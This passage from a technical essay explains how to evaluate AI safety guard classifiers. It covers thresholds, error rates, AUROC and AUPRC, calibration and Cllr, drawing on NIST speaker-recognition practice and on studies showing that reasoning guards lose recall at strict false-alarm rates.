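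Artificial Analysis weighted its three sets equally so that ToxicChat, with 70% of the prompts, wouldn't dominate the result. This is sensible, but it doesn't address the problem of costs. Pooling all the prompts wouldn't either, since the pool would have another prevalence that no customer chose.

It is better to keep the two error rates from each set and calculate the expected cost with the deployment's own prevalence and cost ratio. Ferrer notes that the expected cost is safe to compare across datasets when prevalence and cost ratio are fixed. In the example, the children's service would have a normalised cost of 0.15 with X and 0.22 with Y. For the earlier weapons filter, where θ is −2.3, the costs are 0.60 and 0.35. X costs less when θ is above about −1, and Y does below that. An evaluator whose range for θ extends to both sides of −1 should report both results, because either average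 of F1 would hide that the better choice depends on the customer.

### Whose threshold the comparison uses

Even on a single test set, a difference in F1 can come from the threshold rather than the classifiers' scores. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) present LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. They report F1 at a threshold of 0.5 alongside several measures of the scores, so their results are more informative than most. They chose 0.5 because the mix of harmful and benign items in deployment is often unknown and the guards they tested were trained on data with many different mixes.

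A threshold of 0.5 is a reasonable convention, but it isn't neutral. LLaDA-Guard estimates the LLR and converts it to a probability by assuming that harmful and benign items are equally common, so 0.5 is the right threshold only when θ is 0. For a guard that predicts a verdict word, the meaning of 0.5 also depends on the mix of harmful and benign items in its training data.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all thresholds. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has the highest AUPRC of any guard in the comparison, 90.5, but its F1 is only 69.0. LLaDA-Guard has an AUPRC of 84.5 and an F1 of 77.6. Lek and colleagues take the overall pattern as a sign that LLaDA-Guard's scores are more usable. But they ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, and in the Qwen team's test the same model's F1 on ToxicChat rises from 69.5 in strict mode to 82.8 in loose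 mode. Much of its F1 deficit therefore comes from the choice of threshold. LLaDA-Guard might also gain from a better threshold, so these figures don't settle which would win if both had one. The deficit still matters to a deployer who can't change the threshold, but it may disappear for one who can.

Some comparisons adjust the threshold for one side only. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard that reads safety signals from inside the protected model, reports tuning the guard's thresholds on held-out validation data. Most of the rival guards kept their default settings, and Qwen3Guard again ran in strict mode. If PGuard has a higher F1, some of the difference could come from this tuning. A fair comparison would tune every guard on the same validation data if the intended users will tune theirs, and otherwise leave every guard as its developer shipped it.

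### When a fixed threshold is the right test

Some users can't choose a threshold. A hosted service may return only a flag, and a guard that reasons before it answers may produce nothing more useful than its verdict. For example, Mozilla's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a wrapper that has the model end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". Evaluators can calculate accuracy, precision and F1 using only these verdicts and correct labels.

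Ferrer and colleagues make a stronger argument for testing decisions. If the user will receive a decision, the threshold is part of the product, and a bad threshold is one way the product can fail. Measures that average over thresholds can't detect this failure. Neither can measures that use a threshold chosen on the test data, such as recall at a set false-alarm rate, because nobody can choose it that way in deployment. Ferrer and colleagues recommend expected cost for testing decisions. Accuracy is a special case of expected cost that suits operators who consider the two errors equally bad.

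When the test items are a random sample of the deployment's own traffic, precision estimates the share of flagged items that reviewers will find harmful. A manager can use it to plan staffing without estimating any costs. But the random sample may need to be very large. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 100 harmful items takes about 100,000 labelled requests. This is a good reason to measure recall on a test set with a much higher share of harmful items than real traffic, and then calculate precision for the expected prevalence instead of copying it from the test.

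Other teams can also check results based on verdicts, at least when everyone derives the verdicts in the same way. The Qwen team and Lek and colleagues both tested several guards on ToxicChat. Their F1 scores were 51.3 and 51.2 for Llama Guard 4, 70.8 and 70.6 for WildGuard, and 68.9 and 68.9 for the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode, but 72.9 and 30.2 for the largest version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard. A gap this large suggests that the two teams prompted the model differently or converted its output to a verdict differently, but F1 alone is not enough to tell which. If both had published the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, a reader could at least see whether one setup flagged far fewer items.

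The two rates are also more useful to a deployer than F1. Llama Guard 4 has a 31% miss rate and an 11% false-alarm rate on English answers. If those rates carry over to the deployers' own traffic, the normalised cost is about 0.42 for the children's service and about 11 for the public chatbot. A deployer can't tell from these rates whether a stricter threshold would bring the chatbot's cost below 1.

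## Measuring how well scores separate harmful from benign

Llama Guard 4's model card reports two error rates at a single threshold. To calculate a guard's error rates at stricter or looser thresholds, an evaluator needs its scores for all the test items.

### From one threshold to a curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score, where the guard flags nothing, to a point where it flags everything. Both rates rise as the threshold falls. Scores that carry no information about harm produce a diagonal line. Better scores produce a curve that rises steeply on the left and then levels off.

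Classifiers A and B from the earlier example sort 10,000 prompts into three groups, so the curve has only two points between its ends. Flagging the high group catches 64% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 0.36%. Adding the middle group raises recall to 91% and the false-alarm rate to 9.2%. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) follows the usual practice of joining such points with straight lines. A point on one of these lines corresponds to flagging a random part of a group whose items all have the same score.

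The slope of each line is the group's likelihood ratio, which is its share of all harmful items divided by its share of all benign ones. The slopes are 176 for the high group, 3.1 for the middle group and 0.099 for the low group. Flagging a group is worthwhile if its slope is at least exp(−θ), which is the earlier threshold rule without the logarithm. This limit differs between deployments, so each depends on a different part of the curve. The public chatbot has a limit of 100 and should flag only the high group. The children's service has a limit of 1 and should also flag the middle group. The review queue has a limit of 0.095 and should include all three groups, although the low group only narrowly qualifies.

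The chatbot's range of false-alarm rates is hard to see on an ordinary plot. If the plot is 10 centimetres wide, all rates below 1% fall in the first millimetre. *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (Martin, Doddington and colleagues, 1997) describes the detection error trade-off (DET) plot, which speaker recognition uses instead. It plots the miss rate against the false-alarm rate and scales both axes by the quantiles of a normal distribution. A rate of 0.1% sits at −3.1, 1% at −2.3, 10% at −1.3 and 50% at 0, so strict thresholds get about as much room as loose ones.

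The DET plot is a straight line if the scores of harmful and benign items both follow bell curves, and the line slopes down at 45 degrees if the two curves are also equally wide. The plot is therefore a quick way to check the assumption used earlier to convert a false-alarm budget into a cost ratio.

### Four ways to summarise the curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC) is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* notes that it is equivalent to the Wilcoxon statistic, which tests whether one group tends to have higher values than another. AUROC averages recall over all false-alarm rates with equal weight. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a classifier could catch no harmful items at those rates and still have an AUROC of nearly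 0.99.

An evaluator can compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by setting the threshold at each harmful item's score in turn and averaging the resulting precision values. This area depends mostly on the highest-scoring items, and also on prevalence.

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are the same. It uses only one point of the curve, and the guard's scores determine which one. Brümmer and colleagues show that, for a perfectly calibrated system whose user counts both errors equally, the EER is an upper bound on the error rate at any prevalence. As prevalence rises slightly, the error rate changes in proportion to the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it peaks where the two are equal. But the bound is of little use when harm is rare, because at a prevalence of 0.1%, flagging nothing has an error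 rate of only 0.1%.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate also uses one point on the ROC curve, but the evaluator chooses it in advance. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles (2021)* argues for this measure in privacy research, where an attacker tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. One known attack identifies no training records at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The paper recommends reporting recall at false-alarm rates as low as 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, because one point is only a quick summary.

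| Metric | Classifiers A and B | What it weighs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.937 | All false-alarm rates equally |
| AUPRC | 0.435 | Mostly the highest scores |
| EER | 9.1% | The point where the two error rates are equal |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 64% | The strictest few per cent of thresholds, at one chosen point |

A and B have identical results although B's scores are badly overconfident. If every score s is replaced with g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function, a threshold of g(t) flags exactly the items that t flagged before, so the curve keeps the same points. All four metrics depend only on those points and, for AUPRC, on prevalence. This helps when comparing guards whose scores have different scales, but it also means that none of the four metrics can detect miscalibration.

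### Is the precision-recall curve better when harm is rare?

Many researchers prefer AUPRC for rare events. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that readers of ROC plots draw the wrong conclusions when benign items greatly outnumber harmful ones. A false-alarm rate of 5% looks good on the plot, but in the earlier example the guard's precision at that rate was 1.8%.

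McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the broader claim that AUPRC is the better metric whenever one class is rare. They write both areas in the same form, as averages over the harmful items, with t standing for the score of each:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all items flagged at t]

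The division in the second formula makes false alarms at strict thresholds count for more. Suppose a guard ranks a benign item just above a harmful one, and a new version swaps them. McDermott and colleagues prove that AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is, while AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top. With 100 harmful and 9,900 benign items, any such swap adds about one millionth to AUROC. Swapping the top two items adds 0.005 to AUPRC. If the harmful item instead starts at rank 1,000, with 90 harmful items above it, the gain in AUPRC is over 5,000 times smaller.

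The choice between the two areas should therefore depend on costs. McDermott and colleagues suggest favouring the top of the ranking when false alarms are worse and the lower part when misses are worse. In the review queue, a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, so a developer guided by AUPRC would focus on the top of the ranking when the lower part matters more. For the chatbot, AUPRC emphasises roughly the right end, but its weights come from the test set. If half the prompts in the example were harmful, the AUPRC of A and B would be 0.927 instead of 0.435, even though the curve of error rates would be the same.

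AUPRC can also favour some groups of users over others. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% of items positive in one and 1% in the other, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random reorderings. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalence but showed the same bias when prevalence differed more. A developer who selects guards by AUPRC could therefore neglect languages in which harmful prompts are less common.

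### Guards that reason before they answer

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that a guard can look better at one threshold and be much worse at another. They compared models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with the same models answering directly. The safety tests covered five general-purpose Llama and Qwen models, three reasoning models, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they fine-tuned as a guard. They switched off reasoning in the reasoning models by inserting an empty reasoning section. In both modes, they calculated the score from the two verdict words in the usual way.

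They used nine safety test sets, four of prompts and five of answers, and averaged the results by size. For the fine-tuned guard, the averages were:

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at 5% false alarms | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% false alarms | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% false alarms | 13.8% | 40.0% |
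| Recall at 0.1% false alarms | 3.7% | 19.8% |

The guard is more accurate with reasoning, but its recall is almost three times as high without it at a 1% false-alarm rate, and over five times as high at 0.1%. This difference could determine whether the public chatbot should use the guard. If the rates carry over to the chatbot's traffic, the guard's normalised cost at 0.1% false alarms would be about 1.06 with reasoning, which is worse than having no guard, and 0.90 without reasoning, which is slightly better than having no guard.

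All nine models had higher average recall at 1% false alarms without reasoning. The gap was usually smaller at looser thresholds. At 1% false alarms, Qwen2.5-32B caught 24.1% of harmful items with reasoning and 36.1% without it, but at 15% false alarms it caught 78.1% in both modes. An operator using a loose threshold has little reason to prefer either mode, except that reasoning takes longer.

One classifier can have a higher AUROC than another but lower recall at a strict threshold. Chegini and colleagues also tested hallucination detection, where the model judges whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, turning reasoning on raised AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921 but lowered recall at 1% false alarms from 51.8% to 39.2%. An evaluator who reported only AUROC would have recommended the wrong mode to anyone who needed to keep false alarms at 1%.

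### What near-certain scores do to the ranking

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to how scores change during reasoning. They interrupted the model after each word of its reasoning and recorded the probability it would have given to "Unsafe" at that point. For one safe prompt, this probability climbed from 9% to 99%. Averaged over all the false alarms, it rose steadily to near certainty. Some rise is inevitable because the sample contains only items the model ended up flagging, but a final probability just above 50% would have been enough for inclusion.

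This also explains how reasoning can improve accuracy and still hurt recall. In one comparison, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items without reasoning. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of these and wrongly flagged 63 new ones, leaving 453 false alarms, less than half the original number. But if those 453 score close to 1, an operator can remove them only by raising the threshold above the scores of many harmful items.

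Classifiers A and B have the same ROC curve even though B's scores are more extreme, so extreme scores are not a problem in themselves. Recall falls only if the order of items changes or items with different scores become tied. The order changed in QwQ-32B, where reasoning gave the log-odds of both classes longer tails, so more safe items received very high scores.

Ties may matter even more in some guards. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons about text and images sat at 0 or 1. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. If a guard gives the same score to everything it flags, including 10% of benign items, it can reach a 1% false-alarm rate only by keeping a random tenth of its flags. This also keeps only a tenth of its recall, so the score adds no information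 beyond the guard's verdict.

Rounding can create some of these ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. An evaluator can avoid this by storing the difference between the values for the two verdict words, z_unsafe − z_safe, calculated at higher precision. This difference ranks examples in the same order as the probability but isn't capped at 1. It can't restore distinctions already lost in the model's own calculations.

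Na compared this guard with ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that outputs a score directly. ResponseGuard has a slightly higher F1 on answers, 77.3 against 76.6, and its scores vary enough for an operator to act on them. Setting aside the half of cases with the least confident scores reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. An operator could not do this with the reasoning guard, because nearly all its scores are at 0 or 1. However, Na tested only one reasoning guard, and the two models differ in more than reasoning.

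The same limit applies to the text-only comparison in Na (2026), *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* A small classifier without reasoning reached an average F1 of 82.9, against 82.1 for a reasoning guard trained on the same data. At 1% false alarms, the classifier's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guard's was 10.1%. Na is right that no re-mapping of the scores could close this gap. But the two models have different architectures. The experiment by Chegini and colleagues is better evidence that reasoning causes the loss, because it switches reasoning on and off in the same model.

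Newer models may still have this problem. Near-certain false alarms could also explain why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost almost half its recall under a tighter limit in tests by Ovalle and colleagues.

### Stated confidence, exceptions and remedies

Some guards offer no access to the probabilities of their verdict words, and an evaluator might ask the model to state its confidence instead. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B on a scale from 0 to 100. Average recall at 1% false alarms was:

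| Score | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Stated confidence | 15.5% | 10.0% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence had zero recall on five of the nine sets, including XSTest answers, where the verdict-word probability had 94.9%. Yet the two kinds of score had an average rank correlation above 0.8. The zero recall is probably due to the model stating only a few different numbers. If it gives its highest number to 60% of harmful items and 3% of benign ones, recall is 60% at a 3% false-positive limit and zero at a 1% limit, because no threshold can separate items with the same score. This has little effect on a broad measure of ranking.

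Reasoning doesn't always hurt recall at strict thresholds. On CovidQA, a hallucination test, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% at 1% false alarms with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its false-alarm rate with reasoning was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so the threshold needed little tightening to reach 1%. Among the nine safety sets, Qwen2.5-14B did better with reasoning on three, and K2-Think did better with it on Aegis, catching 40.9% rather than 28.4%. Chegini and colleagues overstate their result when they call the loss consistent across all models and datasets. An operator would have to test both modes on traffic like its own.

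Their preferred remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. If the reasoning scores were exactly 0 or 1, the average would rank all the items flagged after reasoning above all the others, and sort the items within each group by their score without reasoning. Averaging can therefore benefit from the better verdicts that reasoning gives and still rank the flagged items usefully. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone.

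The results on safety are weaker. At 1% false alarms, the average had slightly higher recall than the mode without reasoning for three of the five general-purpose models and lower recall for the other two. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average had 33.0% recall, against 36.1% without reasoning. An operator who needs only a strict threshold would do as well without reasoning and would avoid the second run.

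A simpler remedy is to change the prompt. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall on ToxicChat with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. The instruction must have changed how the scores ranked the items, since shifting every score equally would not have affected recall. Overall, recall was still higher without reasoning.

### Good separation with a bad threshold

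All these recall figures depend on thresholds chosen using the test labels, and an operator can't choose thresholds that way in advance. Chegini and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set, so the 40.0% recall of their fine-tuned guard is an average over nine thresholds. When a test set has few benign items, a 1% false-positive limit also depends on only a handful of them, so the threshold is fitted to those particular items.

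A guard can separate harmful from benign items well but still classify them poorly at its default threshold. On OpenAI's moderation set, the fine-tuned guard's AUROC was 0.950 without reasoning and 0.921 with it, but at a threshold of 0.5 its accuracy was 66.6% without reasoning and 81.4% with it. Llama-3-1B was a more extreme case on ToxicChat, where its AUROC without reasoning was 0.913 but its accuracy was 44.7%. Since only about 7% of those prompts are harmful, it must have flagged more than half of the benign ones.

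These cases also cast doubt on whether reasoning improves a guard's judgement on safety. Accuracy was higher with reasoning for seven of the nine models, but AUROC was higher without it for seven of the nine. Much of the gain in accuracy probably comes from reasoning moving scores to the correct side of 0.5, which a better threshold could also have achieved.

Setting the threshold on separate data is more realistic, but it doesn't guarantee the intended rate. Brümmer and colleagues point out that a threshold chosen for a 1% false-alarm rate gives exactly 1% only on the data used to choose it. On new data, both error rates can change. In their example, a speaker recognition system separated voices almost perfectly, with an EER of about 0.1% on very clean recordings. But it had been calibrated on other recordings, and thresholds calculated from its scores gave error rates far above the EER.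 At some prevalences, always giving the more common answer would have produced fewer errors.

A change in how the operator uses the guard can have a similar effect. Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence of an answer to stop harmful answers early. At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of benign ones. The guard has many chances to raise a false alarm during a long answer, so error rates measured on complete answers don't apply.

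Martin and colleagues made such failures visible in their speaker recognition tests. Developers had to submit yes-or-no decisions as well as scores. The DET plot marked one point for the error rates of those decisions and another for the error rates at the best possible threshold, with a miss counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm. A large distance between the two points means that the developer chose a poor threshold for that weighting.

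## Testing scores as speaker recognition does

The speaker recognition tests that Martin and colleagues described are part of a series that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in 1996. A bank that checks its callers' voices and an intelligence agency that searches through recordings need very different thresholds, so the field faced the guard evaluator's problem early. NIST took 16 years to move from judging decisions at one threshold to judging the scores themselves.

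### From decisions to likelihood ratios

NIST calls each comparison of voices a trial. Same-speaker trials correspond to harmful items and different-speaker trials to benign ones. NIST (2006) judged each system's yes-or-no decisions by a detection cost:

detection cost = C_miss × prior × miss rate + C_fa × (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate

The prior is the share of same-speaker trials in an imagined application, not in the test. NIST set it at 1%, gave a miss a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1, and normalised the result as in earlier sections. NIST required decisions because it considered choosing a threshold a necessary part of any system and a hard research problem in its own right.

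| Evaluation | Cost of a miss and of a false alarm | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to accept | Threshold on LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2008 | 10 and 1 | 1% | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 2010, main test | 1 and 1 | 0.1% | 999 | 6.9 |
| 2012 | 1 and 1 | 1% and 0.1% | 99 and 999 | 4.6 and 6.9 |
| 2024 | 1 and 1 | 1% and 0.5% | 99 and 199 | 4.6 and 5.3 |

The teams knew these parameters in advance, so for over a decade they needed only one good threshold. Then NIST (2010) lowered the prior for its main test to 0.1% and made the two costs equal, which raised the required likelihood ratio a hundredfold. Brümmer and de Villiers, who took part, recall that the teams did not at first know how to calibrate their systems, and that NIST had underestimated how many trials it needed. A NIST briefing put the best thresholds at false-alarm rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. The field's rule of thumb requires at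 least 30 errors for a usable estimate of an error rate, so estimating a rate of 0.1% takes about 30,000 different-speaker trials. NIST eventually supplied about 300,000 per condition where it could.

NIST (2012) no longer asked teams for decisions. It required an LLR for every trial and applied a threshold that it calculated from the costs. It did this at two operating points and averaged the two normalised costs, partly for stability and partly to reward good calibration over a wider range.

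Brümmer and de Villiers point out that if θ is fixed and known, a team can pass off any scores as LLRs by adding a constant to every score so that its preferred threshold matches the official one. When the test uses several operating points, and so several values of θ, adding a constant is not enough, because the distances between scores must also be right.

NIST (2024) kept this design with slightly less extreme priors. It also calculated the cost separately for each group of trials, such as those with two recordings in different languages, and averaged these costs with equal weight. A guard evaluator could do the same with languages or categories of harm, so that good results on English insults don't hide bad ones on Bangla weapons requests.

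Not every evaluation in the field tests calibration. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 speaker verification challenge, ranks systems by equal error rate and uses the lowest achievable detection cost as a secondary metric. Neither metric changes if a system's scores are badly overconfident.

### Actual cost and minimum cost

To test a guard the way NIST tests speaker recognition, an evaluator needs a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for each item. If the guard answers with a verdict word, z_unsafe − z_safe is its log-odds that an item is harmful, given the mix of harmful and safe items in its training data. Subtracting the log of the ratio of harmful to safe items in that mix gives the LLR. Llama Guard's training data has 48% harmful prompts, so this correction changes its score by only 0.08. If the developer hasn't published the mix, the evaluator can skip the correction, and any resulting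 error will count as miscalibration.

The evaluator then picks a θ, flags every item whose LLR is at least −θ, and counts the errors. Brümmer and de Villiers simplify the bookkeeping by replacing prevalence and cost ratio with a single effective prevalence, q, at which the two errors cost the same:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

actual cost = q × miss rate + (1 − q) × false-alarm rate, with both rates at the threshold −θ

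The effective prevalence is 1% for the public chatbot, 50% for the children's service and 91% for the review queue. The minimum cost uses the same formula, but with the threshold that gives the lowest result on the labelled test data. To normalise either cost, divide it by q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. When θ is negative, the result is

normalised cost = miss rate + e^(−θ) × false-alarm rate

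For the chatbot, e^(−θ) is about 100. A false-alarm rate of 1% is therefore as bad as missing every harmful prompt, so a guard has to stay well below that rate to be useful.

The gap between actual and minimum cost is the extra cost caused by miscalibration at that θ. Classifiers A and B from the earlier example both have a normalised minimum cost of 0.18 for the children's service, because they rank prompts in the same order. A's actual cost is also 0.18, but B's is 0.37. A developer can tell from B's two figures that the scores need re-mapping but the model doesn't need to change. If both figures were 0.37, re-mapping would not help.

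The normalised minimum cost can't exceed 1, because the minimum is taken over thresholds that include flagging everything and flagging nothing. The actual cost can exceed 1, and when it does, the operator is better off without the guard. Brümmer and de Villiers note that sufficiently well-calibrated LLRs don't have an actual cost above 1 at any θ, however poor the discrimination. An actual cost above 1 is therefore a sign of miscalibration, if the test is large enough to measure the cost.

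### Averaging the cost over all deployments

Each actual cost applies to a single θ. For systems whose applications are unknown, Brümmer and du Preez (2006) proposed the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*. Cllr is a single number that adds up the actual cost over every value of θ, from minus infinity to infinity.

The sum is easier to follow for one item at a time. Take a harmful item with an LLR of ℓ. The guard misses it whenever the threshold −θ is above ℓ, which is to say for every θ below −ℓ. At each of these values, the miss costs q. Adding them up gives

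∫ 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) dθ, from −∞ to −ℓ, = log(1 + e^(−ℓ))

A benign item causes a false alarm for every θ from −ℓ upwards, at a cost of 1 − q each time, and the same steps give log(1 + e^ℓ). The total for a test set is the average of the harmful items' penalties plus the average of the benign items' penalties. A guard that gives every item an LLR of 0 has a total of 2 log 2, so dividing by this amount sets the score of an uninformative guard to 1:

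Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + e^(−ℓ)) over harmful items + average of log₂(1 + e^ℓ) over benign items]

A perfect guard would score 0. The score has no upper limit, because the penalty for a wrong answer keeps growing with the guard's confidence in it.

Cllr also measures information. When harmful and benign items are equally common, learning an item's class takes one bit of information. The guard's scores supply an average of 1 − Cllr bits, and a negative value means that they mislead anyone who reads them as likelihood ratios. NIST was already calculating Cllr in 2006, as a supplement to the detection cost, for teams that declared their scores to be likelihood ratios.

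### Six items by hand

Suppose a guard gives three harmful items LLRs of 3, 1 and −1, and three benign items LLRs of −3, −1 and 2. The penalties in the third column average 0.81 for the harmful items and 1.20 for the benign ones, so Cllr, the mean of these two averages, is 1.00.

| Item | LLR | Penalty | Value after pooling | New LLR | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | −3 | 0.07 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
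| Benign | −1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | −1 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | 2 | 3.07 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | 3 | 0.07 | 1 | +∞ | 0 |

By this measure, the guard is no better than one that ignores its input, even though it ranks the items fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72. The benign item with an LLR of 2 accounts for half of the total penalty.

To find out how much of the 1.00 is due to miscalibration, the evaluator needs the best Cllr that any re-mapping could achieve without changing the order of the items. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds it in a few steps:

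1. Sort the items by score. Give each harmful item a value of 1 and each benign item a value of 0, and let items with the same score share their average. In the example, the values from the bottom up are 0, then 0.5 for both items at −1, then 1, 0 and 1.
2. Look for neighbours whose values fall as the score rises, and replace both with their average. Here the harmful item at 1 has a higher value than the benign item at 2, so both receive 0.5.
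3. Repeat, treating each pooled group as a block, until the values never fall.
4. Convert each value to log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the share of harmful items in the test. That share is one half in the example, so there is nothing to subtract.

The last three columns of the table show the result. The new penalties average two-thirds in each class, so the minimum Cllr is 0.67. This is the loss from poor discrimination, and the remaining 0.33 is the loss from poor calibration.

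Brümmer and du Preez (2013) prove in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules* that no other order-preserving re-mapping does better on the same data, at any prevalence or under any proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a penalty for a stated probability that is lowest, on average, when the forecaster states the true probability. Actual cost at a single θ is one such penalty, so after pooling, actual cost equals minimum cost at every θ, and minimum Cllr is the average of the minimum costs. Minimum Cllr, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the items, but it weighs errors by their costs.

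The algorithm is fitted to the test labels. In the example, it assigns infinite certainty to two items based on one label each, which nobody would do in a real deployment. On a small test, minimum Cllr is therefore too low, which makes the calibration loss look larger than it is. Brümmer and du Preez recalibrate with smoother functions and use this algorithm as a reference for judging them.

This guard is still useful at some values of θ, despite its Cllr of 1.00. At a θ of 0, its normalised cost is 0.67, which is also the minimum. At a θ of −1.5, where the threshold is 1.5, it misses two of the three harmful items and flags one of the three benign ones, for a normalised cost of 2.2.

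### Two guards with the same accuracy and AUROC

Six items are too few to draw any conclusions about a strict threshold. With two idealised guards whose scores are normally distributed, we can calculate results exactly at any θ.

Calibration restricts how a guard's LLRs can be distributed, because a value of x must be e^x times as probable for harmful items as for benign ones. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, work out what follows if the LLRs of benign items form a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Multiplying this curve by e^x gives the distribution for harmful items, which is another bell curve of the same width, with mean m + s², times a constant factor of e^(m + s²/2). Probabilities must sum to one, so the factor must be 1. The mean is therefore −s²/2 for benign items and +s²/2 for harmful ones.

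In signal detection theory, d′ is the distance between the means of two such curves, measured in standard deviations. For calibrated LLRs, the means are s² apart and the standard deviation is s, so d′ equals s. A guard with a d′ of 3 therefore has benign LLRs centered on −4.5 and harmful ones centered on 4.5, both with a standard deviation of 3. Its equal error rate is the share of a bell curve that lies more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, which is 6.7%.

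An overconfident copy of this guard, with every LLR three times as large, would rank the items in the same order and put the same items above zero.

| | Calibrated guard | Overconfident guard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at an LLR of 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Normalised cost, children's service | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Normalised cost, queue for human review | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Normalised cost, public chatbot | 0.63 | 2.4 |
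| Cllr | 0.24 | 0.42 |

The two guards perform equally well for the children's service, whose threshold is almost exactly zero. For the chatbot, the calibrated guard cuts the cost by over a third compared with having no guard, while the overconfident one more than doubles it.

The chatbot's threshold is an LLR of 4.6, a likelihood ratio of about 100. The overconfident guard reaches it when the true LLR is only about 1.5, a likelihood ratio of less than 5. In a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the calibrated guard misses 514 and raises about 1,200 false alarms, while the overconfident guard misses 161 and raises about 22,000. If each miss counts as 10 false alarms, the cost is about 6,300 for the calibrated guard, 23,700 for the overconfident guard, and 10,000 with the guard switched off.

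Underconfidence does less damage. If the LLRs were half as large as they should be, the chatbot's normalised cost would be 0.94, because the guard would hardly ever flag anything. Brümmer and de Villiers found the same asymmetry in a simulation, where halving the correct LLRs was the only one of several distortions that never did worse than having no system.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer compared the bell curves with a real speaker recognition system on 25 sets of trials, where its equal error rate ranged from 2.9% to 26%. They calculated Cllr from the equal error rate alone, using the formulas for calibrated bell curves, and came within about 2% of the measured minimum Cllr. Guards' scores may fit the curves less well, especially the near-certain scores of reasoning guards.

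### Plotting cost against θ

The table covers three deployments, but an evaluator can calculate the actual and minimum cost at any value of θ. Brümmer and de Villiers plot the two normalised costs as curves against θ, with a horizontal line at 1 for having no guard. The height of the minimum curve shows how well the guard discriminates, and the gap between the curves shows how much cost miscalibration adds.

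In the example, both guards have the same minimum curve, and the calibrated guard's actual curve matches it. The overconfident guard's actual curve rises above the minimum on both sides of zero and crosses a normalised cost of 1 when θ is about −3.3. At θ = −9.2, the strict end of the range for the open release, the overconfident guard's normalised cost is 58 and the calibrated guard's is 0.97, so a deployer there would gain almost nothing from the guard even if it were perfectly calibrated.

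The plot also shows where the test set is too small. Brümmer and de Villiers mark the points beyond which the best threshold produces fewer than 30 false alarms or fewer than 30 misses, and advise caution beyond them. At the chatbot's threshold, the calibrated guard has a false-alarm rate of 0.12%, so the evaluator needs about 25,000 benign items to get 30 false alarms, but only 60 harmful items to get 30 misses. At the review queue's threshold, the guard misses only 1.1% of harmful items, so the evaluator needs about 2,700 harmful items but fewer than 150 benign ones. A test set with a few thousand items of each kind would therefore be adequate for the queue but have far too few benign items for the chatbot.

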